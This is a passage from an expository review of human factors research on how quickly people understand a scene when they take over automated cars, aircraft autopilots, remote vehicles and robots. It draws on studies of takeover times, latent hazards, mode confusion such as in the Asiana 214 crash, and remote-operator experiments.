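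The hazard also narrowed what people looked at when time was very short. At the end of the one-second videos, 48 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was no hazard, compared with 10 per cent if there was one. Those who saw a hazard also placed the other cars less accurately. Witnesses to a crime similarly tend to stare at the weapon. In videos of three seconds or more, a hazard did not significantly affect how well people rebuilt the scene.

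The 2020 results also support the suspicion that 20 seconds is too high an estimate of the time needed to judge large differences in speed. Many of the cars in these videos were 20 km/h faster or slower than the participant's. When there was no hazard, speed judgements improved significantly between one and three seconds and hardly at all between three and nine.

A success rate of 75 to 80 per cent is still low for an emergency. In his doctoral dissertation, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu (2020) takes this as a sign that people will have difficulty taking over in such conditions, even with nine seconds. He and his co-authors would prefer the car to make these decisions itself where possible, for example through automatic emergency braking.

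### Dangers that have not appeared yet

A stopped car in the lane ahead is easier to notice than a latent hazard, which is a danger that has not appeared yet but is suggested by what the driver can see. For example, a lorry parked just before a crossing may be hiding a pedestrian. To recognise this hazard, the driver has to understand what the lorry's position means and then watch the place where a pedestrian might appear.

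Building a working picture of a moving scene seems to take longer than deciding how to avoid a visible obstacle. In a driving simulator, Samuel and colleagues (2016) issued takeover requests 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as reliably as when they had been driving all along.

Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) compared shorter warnings in a simulator experiment that Lu, Happee and de Winter also discuss. Fifty people played a computer game on a tablet while the car drove itself for most of a 45-minute trip. As the car approached each of eight latent hazards, one group got four seconds' warning that they would have to take over, and the other got six. None of the hazards turned into an emergency. An eye tracker recorded whether the drivers looked at them.

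Drivers given four seconds looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards on average, and those given six seconds looked at 47 per cent. The experiment had no group that drove by hand throughout, so automation may not have caused all of the misses. Drivers probably understood fewer hazards than they looked at, because a driver can look at a parked lorry without realising that someone may step out from behind it.

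### What makes the picture take longer

These experiments suggest that the time a person needs to understand a scene grows with the number of relevant moving objects. Even after 20 seconds, participants counted six cars less accurately than four. Coster found that their accuracy also levelled off sooner with four cars. People were also worse at judging the position and speed of cars that were further away. In takeover experiments, by contrast, other traffic delays the first input by only about half a second, so a driver's takeover time is a poor measure of how much longer a busy road takes to understand.

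Usually only some of the things in view matter. In a 1997 experiment by Leo Gugerty, whose method Lu and colleagues adapted, people remembered fewer cars correctly when there were more of them, but they remembered the most hazardous ones best. A driver who only has to brake can ignore most of the cars behind her, but one who wants to change lanes needs to know about the car coming up in the lane she is moving into.

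The time needed also depends on the level of understanding required. In Endsley's terms, counting and placing cars is perception. Judging their speeds is a step towards projection, because position and speed together indicate where a car will be in a few seconds. Recognising a latent hazard requires comprehension and projection. However, the experiments do not give a fixed time for each level. People may need 20 seconds to notice that a car is slightly slower than theirs, but much less time to see that they are about to hit something.

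For this reason, Lu and colleagues conclude that no single time budget can suit every traffic situation. The question the operator has to answer is probably a better guide to the time needed than the size of the scene. If the operator only has to decide whether the robot at the fence may reverse, she has to follow one woman with a pushchair, and a few seconds may be enough. If the robot has to cross the road, the operator must judge the speed of vehicles from both directions and consider who might step out between parked cars.

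### Why real scenes may take more or less time

The motorway in the 2017 videos was simpler than a real one, with no bends and with cars that kept to their lanes and never changed speed. Participants saw it on a single monitor and could not look around by turning their heads. They knew they would have to rebuild the scene, and they saw the correct answer after each video, so they could practise. Nobody had been asleep or absorbed in a game. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real automated car may need more time than these results suggest.

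The participants were young, and many were engineering students, who tend to have better spatial skills than most people. Participants who drove more often were more accurate at placing cars and judging speeds, so the results could differ for experienced drivers.

The scoring method could make people seem slower than they are. Participants had to turn a view from the driver's seat into an overhead plan, and they could forget some cars while placing others. The correct choices in the 2020 experiment show that people may know something when they need it but be unable to reproduce it afterwards.

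The times probably apply least well to someone taking over in an unfamiliar place. Every participant knew what a motorway was and had seen many examples of this one. A car could be in only one of three lanes, which helps to explain why participants learned which lanes the cars were in within three seconds. A pavement or a storeroom has no lanes, and a person or a trolley may move in any direction. An operator who has never seen the place must work out where things can move before she can tell which matter.

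## Confusion about what the machine is doing

The motorway videos tested whether people understood the traffic, but a person who takes over also needs to know which of the machine's functions are still working, what target they are following, and which of them her own input will switch off. The operator at the fence may know exactly where the woman with the pushchair is but not whether the robot will stop by itself when the operator pushes the joystick forward.

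Mode confusion is a false belief about which operating state, or mode, a machine is in. It often leads to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Operators who know which mode the machine is in can also be surprised this way if they do not know how that mode behaves.

### How the confusion arises

Most of the research is on airliners, whose autopilots have many modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, cite Donald Norman's point that designers can cause errors by making people do something one way in one mode and another way in another. In one airliner, pilots entered descent rates and descent angles through the same display. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees, so pilots had to check the mode to know which one the aircraft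 would follow.

Early automation changed mode only when its operator told it to. Later systems also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target or to keep it out of danger, and an input can have side effects that depend on when it is made. Before a 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the aircraft was so close to that target, the selection also switched on a mode that idled the engines and maintained speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

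A fault can also change the mode. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice blocked the speed probes on Air France flight 447. The autopilot then disconnected and the flight controls switched to a different set of rules for responding to the pilots' inputs, so the crew had to take over an aircraft that behaved differently than it had before the fault.

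Weak indications make such changes easy to miss. Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display where the glideslope indication had disappeared.

### What pilots knew about their autopilots

The glideslope failure was part of an experiment in which 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long flight in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing conversion training for it. The flights included events designed to reveal what the pilots knew about the automation.

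One question was how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, drives the throttles to take-off power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who pulls the throttles back before then must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

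Some pilots also confused setting a target with telling the aircraft to follow it. They typed in a new route or altitude but forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, so the aircraft carried on as before. Five of the six pilots in training did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. Experience helped less with the rare emergencies. Some pilots could describe the modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

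The experiment is more than thirty years old, and some of its data are pilots' statements about what they would do. Some pilots who forgot the autothrottle argued they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubt this, because a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has no reason to hold them.

### How often automation surprises pilots

De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three automation surprises a year. Nine in ten surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one surprise in the survey led to damage.

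De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. In the first, pilots trust the automation too much, stop checking it and lose track of the situation. In the second, they interpret what they see through a frame, in Landman's sense, and are surprised when they realise the frame no longer fits, which may be long after the machine first departed from their expectations.

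| Question about the last surprise | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what revealed it? | The pilot, 89%; an alerting system, 7%; a colleague, 5% |
| Did trust in the automation change? | No, 59%; fell by a marked amount, 9% |
| What caused it? (several answers allowed) | System malfunction, 63%; wrong manual input, 24%; lack of system knowledge, 19% |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the second explanation fits better than excessive trust. If pilots trusted the automation too much, they would depend on alarms or colleagues to discover the problem, and one bad experience would sharply reduce their trust. Because aircraft systems rarely fail, De Boer and Dekker interpret the many reports of malfunction as a sign that pilots did not understand the system.

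The evidence on causes is weaker than it looks. The paper reports that pilots blamed too much trust in 12 per cent of cases and lost awareness in 8 per cent, but those are shares of the 315 reasons they gave. As shares of the 180 surprises, they are 21 and 14 per cent. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is a share of surprises, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge. Pilots also can't report surprises they never noticed, and they may prefer to blame the equipment over their own inattention. Still, in most cases no alarm alerted the pilot that the machine was doing something unexpected, so a designer cannot assume that a takeover request will come before the pilot needs to step in.

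### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in good weather, and three passengers died. The captain at the controls was new to the 777, and the instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role. Air traffic control had told them to keep their speed up until five miles from the runway, and the plane was much too high. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reconstructs the approach from the NTSB's report.

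| What the crew did | What the automation did | What the pilot flying believed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected "flight level change" to descend faster | Added thrust and raised the nose, to climb to 3,000 feet | The mode would reduce thrust and steepen the descent |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | Put the autothrottle in "hold", in which it does not control speed | The autothrottle was still looking after the speed |
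| Continued below 500 feet | Left the engines at idle while the speed fell past its target of 137 knots | The autothrottle would add thrust when needed |
| Raised the nose when the instructor said "It's low" | Still added no thrust, so the aircraft slowed further | The remark was about height, not speed |

The climb happened because less than a minute earlier the pilot had set 3,000 feet as the altitude for an aborted landing, and had apparently forgotten it. His response was quick and, given his understanding of the machine, sensible. But when he pulled back the levers to correct the thrust, he also stopped the automation from controlling the speed.

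Hold mode is meant to make takeover easy. In older aircraft, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle before briefly adjusting the thrust. The NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains that in hold mode, the autothrottle detects the pilot's hand on the levers and yields control of the thrust. The 777's autothrottle could re-engage automatically if the speed fell too low, but not from hold mode.

For 10 seconds, the cockpit display showed the change to hold mode, but none of the three pilots noticed. The instructor was busy with the flaps, and the pilot flying had not announced the mode he selected. Investigators told AeroSafety World that when the speed then fell too low, the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice and the pilot flying took at least 24. They attribute much of the delay to the crew's belief that the autothrottle was working, since people look less often at things they think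 the machine is controlling. Fatigue and a heavy workload also contributed.

An alarm sounded as the speed dropped to 120 knots. Four seconds later, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014), the instructor tried to add thrust. By then the aircraft was below 100 feet and could not climb away in time. Pilots in the simulator had also taken about four seconds to respond to an unexpected stall.

The crew also came close to undoing the error by accident. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, which show how to steer the aircraft, had been off at the same time. The crew switched off each one, but NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation notes that the two were never off together.

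How much the design was to blame is disputed. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) puts the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed first. It lists as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued, as KQED reports, that the autothrottle should have protected it even in hold. Other pilots have also misunderstood this mode. AINonline's *Asiana 214* reports that an Asiana instructor knew of at least three earlier cases. Four years after the crash, an investigator writing for Informa Markets asked a 777 captain whether the autothrottle would re-engage from hold, and the captain answered incorrectly.

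### Cars that hand back only some of the driving

A car with driver assistance can have the same problem as the 777, because steering, speed control and emergency braking are separate functions that respond differently to the driver's inputs. Pressing the brake usually cancels cruise control. In some cars, turning the wheel cancels automatic steering but leaves cruise control on, so a driver who steers round a stopped car may find her car accelerating once the lane ahead is clear. Pressing the accelerator typically overrides cruise control's braking until the driver releases the pedal, while automatic steering continues.

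Pressing the accelerator while driving automation was on played a part in a fatal crash at Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing next to it. He testified that he had expected the car to brake for obstacles. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly responsible. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

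Drivers may also think that assistance is on when it is off. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023, its recall report listed drivers' failure to recognise that automatic steering has been cancelled or was never engaged as one of the dangers of misuse. Drivers can easily miss this on a straight road, because a car without steering assistance drifts slowly at first.

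The trusting drivers on the Swedish test track, by contrast, knew that the system was on but misjudged what it would do. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* treats misidentifying the current mode and not understanding how it behaves as separate causes of mode confusion. A brighter "on" light would help drivers identify the mode but not predict what the system will do.

### Robots under shared control

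Robots often keep some functions automatic while a person controls the rest. Suppose an operator moves the arm of a legged robot that balances by itself. As the arm reaches forward, the robot may shift its body to keep its balance, which also moves the camera. The operator sees the view tilt in a way she didn't command, and may counteract the movement that is keeping the robot upright.

Collision avoidance can cause the opposite confusion, in which she gives a command and nothing happens. The arm may have stopped because software predicts a collision, a joint has reached its limit, the network has dropped the command or the motors have failed. These can look the same on video but call for different responses. If she switches collision avoidance off to reach into a crowded box, she has to remember later that it is off.

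Controlling a gripper with a joystick also requires modes. Placing the gripper anywhere, at any angle, and opening and closing it involves seven quantities: three directions of movement, three of rotation, and the grip. A two-axis joystick controls two of these at a time, so the operator needs at least four modes and a way to switch between them. The same push may move a cup forward in one mode and tip it over in another. An operator who takes over from a colleague may find the joystick in whichever mode the colleague used last.

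Switching modes takes time even when nobody makes a mistake. Laura Herlant, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa measured this in 2016 with the Kinova JACO, a robotic arm designed for people with limited use of their own arms. Able-bodied users spent about 17 per cent of their time on a task switching modes, and they were more satisfied when software switched for them. But automatic switching changes the machine's state without a command from the user, which is how many of the pilots' surprises began, so it may suit a practised user better than someone who has just connected.

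### Fewer modes, clearer signs and confirmed transfers

Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes, and the NTSB called for a simpler design after the Asiana crash. This is the most dependable remedy, because operators cannot confuse modes that do not exist. Manufacturers do have good reasons to add modes, since different customers want them and one mode may save fuel while another is more precise. But for someone who rarely takes over, a few predictable modes are probably better than many efficient ones. A remote operator's desk could offer only "robot drives" and "you drive, robot still stops for obstacles", and leave anything else to specialists.

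The second remedy is to show clearly who controls what. The Asiana cockpit displayed "hold", the name of a mode, and the crew had to know what it meant for their speed. "Speed: pilot" would have needed no interpretation, though a busy crew might still have missed it. Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because the operator's eyes are often busy. Operators would soon ignore a sound that marked every routine change, so designers should probably reserve it for when a function passes to the person or stops altogether.

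Pilots already confirm transfers of control with each other. In the cockpit recording transcribed in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013), the Asiana captain said "I have control sir" about half an hour before the crash, and the instructor acknowledged it 1.7 seconds later. There was no such exchange when speed control passed from the autothrottle to the pilot. An automated system could prompt for the same acknowledgement and list the functions it is handing over.

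Sarter and Woods discuss a version of this, "management by consent", in which every person and machine in the team must agree to an input before it takes effect. They point out that checking everything would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. The robot at the fence is standing still, so a two-second confirmation does almost no harm there, but a driver swerving round a child must not have to confirm anything first. In a moving car, the driver's input should take effect at once. The car should keep its emergency braking available and then tell her, within a second or so, which functions she now controls.

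## Remote operators joining a vehicle they were not watching

In small laboratory experiments, people who had never seen a stopped car's surroundings could choose a direction for it in about five or six seconds. When they had to accept a request for help, work out the problem and enter a manoeuvre, they took about half a minute. There seems to be no comparable figure for how long a person needs before they can safely drive a vehicle they have just connected to.

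### What is missing at the operator's desk

A remote operator has no memory of the street, cannot feel the vehicle move, often cannot hear what is around it, and sees the scene only as a few flat pictures on a screen. For these reasons, Mutzenich expects a remote operator to need a longer look at the scene than a driver in the seat (*Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, psychology thesis, Royal Holloway, University of London, 2022).

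In one of Mutzenich's experiments, a 27-inch monitor filled about 60 degrees of the viewer's horizontal field of view. Operators try to make up for a narrow view by looking around. In early field trials she describes, operators whose semi-automated vehicle ran into trouble first searched the scene with its cameras, even though the automatic panning took 18 seconds.

People can tell from a sound where to look. Mutzenich cites a simulated driving experiment in which a car approached fast from behind. People looked in the mirror sooner when they heard a horn from behind than when they heard it from another direction. A remote operator without sound has to find the car by sight.

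Being out of physical danger may make remote operators less careful, and it does not always keep them calm. In *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025), people remotely operated simulated vehicles, and events such as a child running out from behind a bus left them uneasy for some time. The child upset some of them so much that they missed the next event.

The network adds a delay between the scene and the operator. When Jernberg and Andersson's participants drove a real vehicle on a Swedish test track, the round trip took at least 155 milliseconds. That delay can make steering harder, but it is a very small part of the time an operator needs to understand the scene.

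### What people notice in a remote video

In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied what people take from a remote scene. Ten drivers used their own computers to watch eight silent clips filmed from a driver's viewpoint on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. When each clip stopped, they said aloud, in their own words, what was happening and what they thought would happen next.

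| What people mentioned | When asked what was happening | When asked what would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The road and its surroundings | 30% | 13% |
| Their own position and what they were doing or would do | 21%, plus a share of the manoeuvres below | 43% |
| Other vehicles and road users | 26%, plus a share of the manoeuvres below | 25% |
| Manoeuvres by any vehicle | 23% | counted in the rows above |
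| Hazards | 1% | 19% |

People hardly mentioned hazards until the researchers asked about the future. An operator asked only to report what she sees may therefore leave out a lorry that could be hiding a pedestrian, although she might think of it if asked what could go wrong. People also rarely mentioned speed. Statements about it made up about 3 per cent of the answers to the first question, calculated from the published percentages. That fits the motorway experiments, in which people took longer to judge speed than to count cars, but the clips had no engine noise, and people may not mention everything they notice.

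Participants also drew conclusions from small details. In one clip, all of them mentioned the courier van in front, and some worked out that its driver was looking for an address and would stop to deliver a parcel. An automated car might detect the van without expecting it to stop.

The percentages depend on what the clips showed and would differ on a street full of pedestrians. People in a pilot study were unsure what to say, so the researchers played an example description before the main experiment, which may have influenced the answers. Because the study had ten participants, it is better evidence of the kinds of things people notice than of how often they notice them.

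Participants often mixed the present and the future in one answer, for example by describing a bend and saying they would slow down for it. Mutzenich and colleagues conclude that people build up comprehension and prediction together, not one after the other. Mutzenich later wrote 48 questions about sixteen driving clips, covering perception, comprehension and prediction, and analysed which ones the same people tended to get right. The questions grouped by subject, such as hazards or other road users, and each group mixed the three levels. The groups explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in the answers, so this is weak evidence about how awareness is organised, but it does not support estimating an operator's time by adding a fixed number of seconds for each of Endsley's levels.

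### An extra picture that lowered awareness

To test whether seeing behind the vehicle helps an operator, Mutzenich showed 96 drivers sixteen clips, with or without a rear-view picture and with or without sound, and then asked them questions about each scene. A correct answer counted only if the participant was also confident in it, because Mutzenich wanted to measure knowledge that an operator would act on. Participants consistently scored lower when the rear-view picture was present, although she had expected the highest scores when they had both the rear view and the sound.

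One likely reason is that the rear-view picture took attention away from the road ahead. In the 2021 clips, it was inset in the top left corner of the screen, where a British driver would expect the mirror. The questions may also have put the rear view at a disadvantage, because nearly all 48 were about things in front of the car or beside it, such as a road sign, the colour of a traffic light or a cyclist who had stopped. Looking at the rear view could therefore lower participants' scores but had little chance of raising them.

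Mutzenich concludes that the value of extra information depends on what the operator has to do. Operators still need a rear view to reverse the robot away from the fence, but it may distract them when they are deciding whether an object ahead is an empty bag. A sensible design would show the rear view when the task requires it or the operator asks for it.

### Choosing a direction for a stopped car

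Mutzenich's clearest measurement of time comes from an experiment in which people had to get a stopped car moving again. She filmed from a 360-degree camera on the roof of a car parked at places in Surrey where an automated car might stop, including roadworks, closed gates, dead ends and streets with an object in the road. Fifty-two drivers each watched 60 of the videos and pressed a key to send the car forward, left, right or into reverse. They watched half on a monitor, dragging the picture with a mouse to look around, and half in a virtual-reality headset, turning their heads.

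Participants took 5.81 seconds on average with the monitor and 4.65 seconds with the headset. They also chose correctly more often with the headset, though they were highly accurate with both. Looking around is probably faster by turning the head than by dragging a picture. Part of the 1.16-second gap could be due to timing, because the headset videos started automatically while participants started the monitor videos with a key.

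Six seconds is about twice the average takeover time of drivers in automated cars, but takeover time ends at the driver's first input, which may come before she understands the traffic. These participants had to understand enough to pick one of four answers, much like the people who watched the motorway videos and chose the right lane before they could say how many cars were around them.

Several features of the experiment made the choice easier than a real request would be:

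- Participants knew that the car was facing the way it wanted to go, and that they should reverse only if nothing else was possible.
- They could answer as soon as they knew what to do, even if the road was not yet clear, because the car would wait until it was safe.
- A cross on the screen for five seconds before each video gave them time to get ready, and they had practised on eight other videos.

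The videos also left out the hardest cases. Mutzenich filmed 90 scenes, and four researchers judged each one independently. They rejected 22 because the correct answer was open to dispute. If about a quarter of scenes filmed as typical problems have no agreed answer, operators will sometimes have good reason to hesitate. The accuracy figures exclude those cases.

### Half a minute to handle a request

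In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml simulated more of a control-centre operator's work than pressing one of four keys. Eighteen drivers aged 19 to 35 sat in front of three stacked screens at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The top screen played a video from a car, including its mirror views. The middle one showed the reported problem, a map and information about the vehicle, and the bottom one was a touch screen with a plan of the road.

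Participants accepted each request, looked at the situation and entered a solution with a pen. Depending on the block of trials, they labelled the obstacle as free, static or moving, drew a path around it, or tapped a series of waypoints. The researchers measured the time from accepting the request to submitting the answer.

| What the participant entered | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
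| A label for the obstacle | 28.1 s | 6.8 s |
| A drawn path | 33.6 s | 13.5 s |
| Waypoints | 36.3 s | 14.8 s |

The differences between the methods could be due to chance, and even if they are real, they are small compared with the time all three methods have in common. Labelling an obstacle takes only a tap or two, so operators probably spent most of the 28 seconds watching the video, reading the dashboard and finding the obstacle on the plan. The path and waypoint methods also had about twice the spread, which suggests that some people struggled to enter what they had decided.

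Participants got faster as the experiment went on, partly because each person saw the same six situations three times. Nick and colleagues report that participants took longer on some videos the first time, especially those with pedestrians or cyclists. An operator seeing a street for the first time would therefore probably need longer than the averages. Nick and colleagues give no error rate, so it is not clear how many of the submitted manoeuvres would have been safe.

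The dashboard may have taken up more time than it saved. Participants rated the relevance of each kind of information from 1 to 7. All of them gave the front view a 7, while the mirrors averaged 5.0, the vehicle's speed 2.6, and the map 1.7. Some of the lower-rated information would matter more in practice. For example, nobody needed the map because all six problems could be solved from the picture, but an operator sending a robot around a closed street would need to know where the next street leads.

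The Karlsruhe times are about five times as long as Mutzenich's. The two groups had similar amounts of choice, at least when labelling obstacles, but Mutzenich's participants looked at one picture that already showed the problem. Any single time quoted for an operator who was not watching the vehicle should therefore come with a description of what the operator had to read and enter.

### Fog, and answers given too early

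Looking longer does not help if the picture lacks the necessary information. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues tested this at the German Aerospace Center in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*. Thirty-seven drivers assisted a simulated automated shuttle that had to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic. The signal it normally received from the traffic lights had failed, so it stopped and asked for help. The participant had to find a gap between the cars, cyclists and pedestrians and press a button to start the turn.

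Each participant made 24 turns. In half of them, fog limited visibility to 25 metres. The researchers also varied the camera view and, in half of the turns, used the vehicle's other sensors to draw boxes around the relevant road users. The clear-weather column averages the turns with and without boxes.

| Outcome | Clear weather | Fog | Fog with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per turn | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
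| Self-rated awareness (−14 to 46) | 25.6 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle at the start of the turn | 27.0 m | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| Mental demand (1 to 21) | 10.5 | 17.6 | 12.5 |

Schrank and colleagues describe the collision figure as a share of trials, but some of their values exceed 1, so some turns seem to have included more than one collision.

Fog made collisions almost four times as common but had no significant effect on how long people took to decide, even though they rated their own awareness much lower in fog. One explanation is that waiting would not have helped much. An oncoming car at 40 km/h covers 25 metres in 2.3 seconds, so participants without the boxes could not see whether a gap was long enough to complete the turn. The safe response would have been to refuse, but the experiment did not offer that option.

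The mean decision time was 23.5 seconds without the boxes and 28.3 seconds with them, and individual times ranged from 7 to 94 seconds. Participants spent much of this time waiting for a gap, because 5 to 12 vehicles passed in each lane before the first gap appeared. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how long people needed to understand the junction. Participants also saw the same junction in every trial, so after the first few trials they were already familiar with it.

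Schrank and colleagues conclude that quick decisions reduce safety, since the boxes made people slower and reduced collisions. But people decided faster with a view from directly overhead (23.8 seconds) than with one from above and behind the shuttle (26.9 seconds), and in fog without boxes they also had fewer collisions with the overhead view (0.23 per turn against 0.65). So slower decisions are not necessarily safer, and what the operator can see matters at least as much as how long she looks.

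Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend that companies avoid giving remote operators time-critical tasks or setting time limits for answering. There would probably have been fewer collisions on a real road, where people might be more careful than in a simulation. The researchers suspect that some participants turned even when they thought it unsafe, because a crash would have no real consequences.

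### Several vehicles asking at once

When one operator oversees several vehicles, a request for help may have to wait before the operator sees it. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Participants could control one car and watch a second while the others waited in a list.

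The participants chose between paths that the car suggested, placed waypoints, or drew the path with the mouse. They left more requests unfinished as the number of cars grew, and the increase was much steeper when they drew the path. They also took longer to attend to waiting cars, which could block a lane because overtaking was not allowed. Choosing a suggested path gave the shortest waits and the fewest unfinished requests.

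Attending to a second car also affected how participants drove the first. With several requests, they spent more than a quarter of their looking time on the secondary view. Their paths were about 17 per cent further from the lane centre with two requests than with one. Their workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four on a 20-point scale.

These results mostly reflect how much work each method involves. Guiding a car through the 600 metres took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing, unless the participant zoomed out. A participant could understand every scene and still run out of time. Colley and colleagues did not use a questionnaire or test of situational awareness, so the experiment cannot show whether people understood less when they guided more cars.

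The time an operator needs to understand a scene is only part of the vehicle's wait. If the Karlsruhe average of about 30 seconds applied to a control centre, the fourth of four simultaneous requests would wait about 90 seconds before anyone looked at it. Suggested paths could shorten this wait, but an operator in a hurry may approve one she has not understood. In Colley and colleagues' study, the car did not check whether a chosen path would get it through the roadworks.

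### From answering a question to driving

All of these experiments measured remote assistance. In Mutzenich's experiment, the car would wait until the road was clear, and in Colley and colleagues' simulation, the car avoided collisions and controlled its own speed. An operator could therefore give a useful answer while knowing little about the traffic.

The German junction is an exception. The operator only pressed a button, but the right answer depended on the speed and distance of every approaching vehicle, and the shuttle did not stop her from choosing badly. What an operator has to know depends more on which dangers the vehicle will still handle after she answers than on whether she uses a button or a steering wheel. A company that wants quick answers from operators who were not watching should ask about things that stay still, such as whether an object is an empty bag, and leave the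 timing of the manoeuvre to the vehicle.

A remote driver needs to know where the lane runs, what is moving towards the vehicle and how the vehicle responds to her inputs. Shi and colleagues describe two forms of remote driving. In continuous remote driving, a person drives the whole trip from a distance. In event-based remote driving, she takes over when the automation reaches a situation it cannot solve, and hands control back afterwards. Only event-based remote driving involves a cold takeover, but the driving experiments have mostly measured people who were already driving.

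Jernberg and Andersson's participants drove the same course from start to finish, and those who drove the real vehicle had practice laps first. In another of Mutzenich's studies, five people remotely drove a pallet truck in a warehouse. The study timed each job from picking up the pallet to putting it down, so it measured how long the work took, not how long the operators needed to understand the situation.

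To measure how long remote operators take to drive safely, researchers would have to connect them to a vehicle mid-journey and record their stabilisation time, as they do with drivers in cars. Those drivers needed up to about 40 seconds, even though they were in the seat and had seen the road earlier. A remote operator who had not been watching would probably need longer than a driver in the car with the same vehicle and traffic, because she also has to learn the street and the camera views, but no experiment here confirms this.

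Until somebody measures how long remote operators need to take over a vehicle they were not watching, the safest approach is to avoid situations that require a quick takeover. Colley and colleagues cite Cummings and colleagues, who consider it unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. They would limit remote takeovers to vehicles moving at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) or already pulled over.

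Remote operators can also be unsure when to hand control back. In a Swedish project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events, two of which required them to drive. They complained that they could not see all around the truck and did not know when it could drive itself again. An unsure operator may keep control too long or return it too early.

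### Ships, trains and working fleets

Operators of remote ferries, ships and trains can also have to join a vehicle they were not watching, but there appear to be fewer measurements of how long they take to understand a scene than there are for road vehicles. Colley and colleagues draw on Kari and Steinert's work on the human factors of remote ship operation and consider that many of these factors also apply to cars. The times probably do not transfer between vehicle types, though. A large ship can take minutes to stop, so its operator has to predict much further ahead than someone looking at a parked car. A train operator does not steer but must know whether the line is clear beyond the camera's view.

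Companies that run driverless taxis are better placed to measure cold takeovers because their staff answer real requests about streets they were not watching. The most useful figures would be the time from connection to answer, including the slowest cases, and the proportion of wrong answers. An average time would be of little use without an error rate, since the German participants crashed far more often in fog even though they answered about as quickly as in clear weather.

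Most of the evidence so far comes from volunteers. Schrank and colleagues note that there are hardly any professional remote operators to recruit, and that their training and duties are not standardized. Professionals may be faster, because they know the interface and have seen similar problems, or slower, because a wrong answer has real consequences. The experiments are also small. Nick and colleagues calculate that a study of their design needs at least 36 people, twice as many as they had, to detect differences between ways of entering an answer.

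## Taking over a robot in the middle of a failed task

A driver who takes over an automated car usually knows what the car was doing, because it was following the road. An operator who takes over a robot halfway through a household job has a harder time telling what it was doing. Suppose a robot with two arms on a wheeled base stops while loading a dishwasher. Its right hand has closed on the rim of a glass above the upper rack, and its left hand is holding the rack. The robot requests help, and an operator who has never seen this kitchen connects to it.

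### What the operator has to find out

The operator can see at a glance that she is looking at a kitchen with an open dishwasher, but she can't tell whether the robot was putting a glass in or taking it out, because the two can look the same in a still picture. If the dishwasher has already run, the glass belongs in a cupboard.

She also needs to know what the robot has already done. It may have tried to place the glass three times and pushed a plate sideways each time. If she doesn't know this, she may well try the same movement again.

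Her first move depends on why the robot stopped:

| Why the robot stopped | A sensible first move |
|---|---|
| The glass is touching one of the rack's prongs | Lift the glass a little before moving it sideways |
| The glass is slipping out of the fingers | Support it from below or lower it onto something |
| The arm cannot reach any further | Pull the rack out or move the base |
| The camera has lost sight of the rack | Move the camera and let the robot continue |

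The robot may misdiagnose the problem. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which software helped people identify faults in a simulated system. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it. If the robot reports "out of reach", the operator should therefore check the arm on video before she drives the base forward with a glass in the rack.

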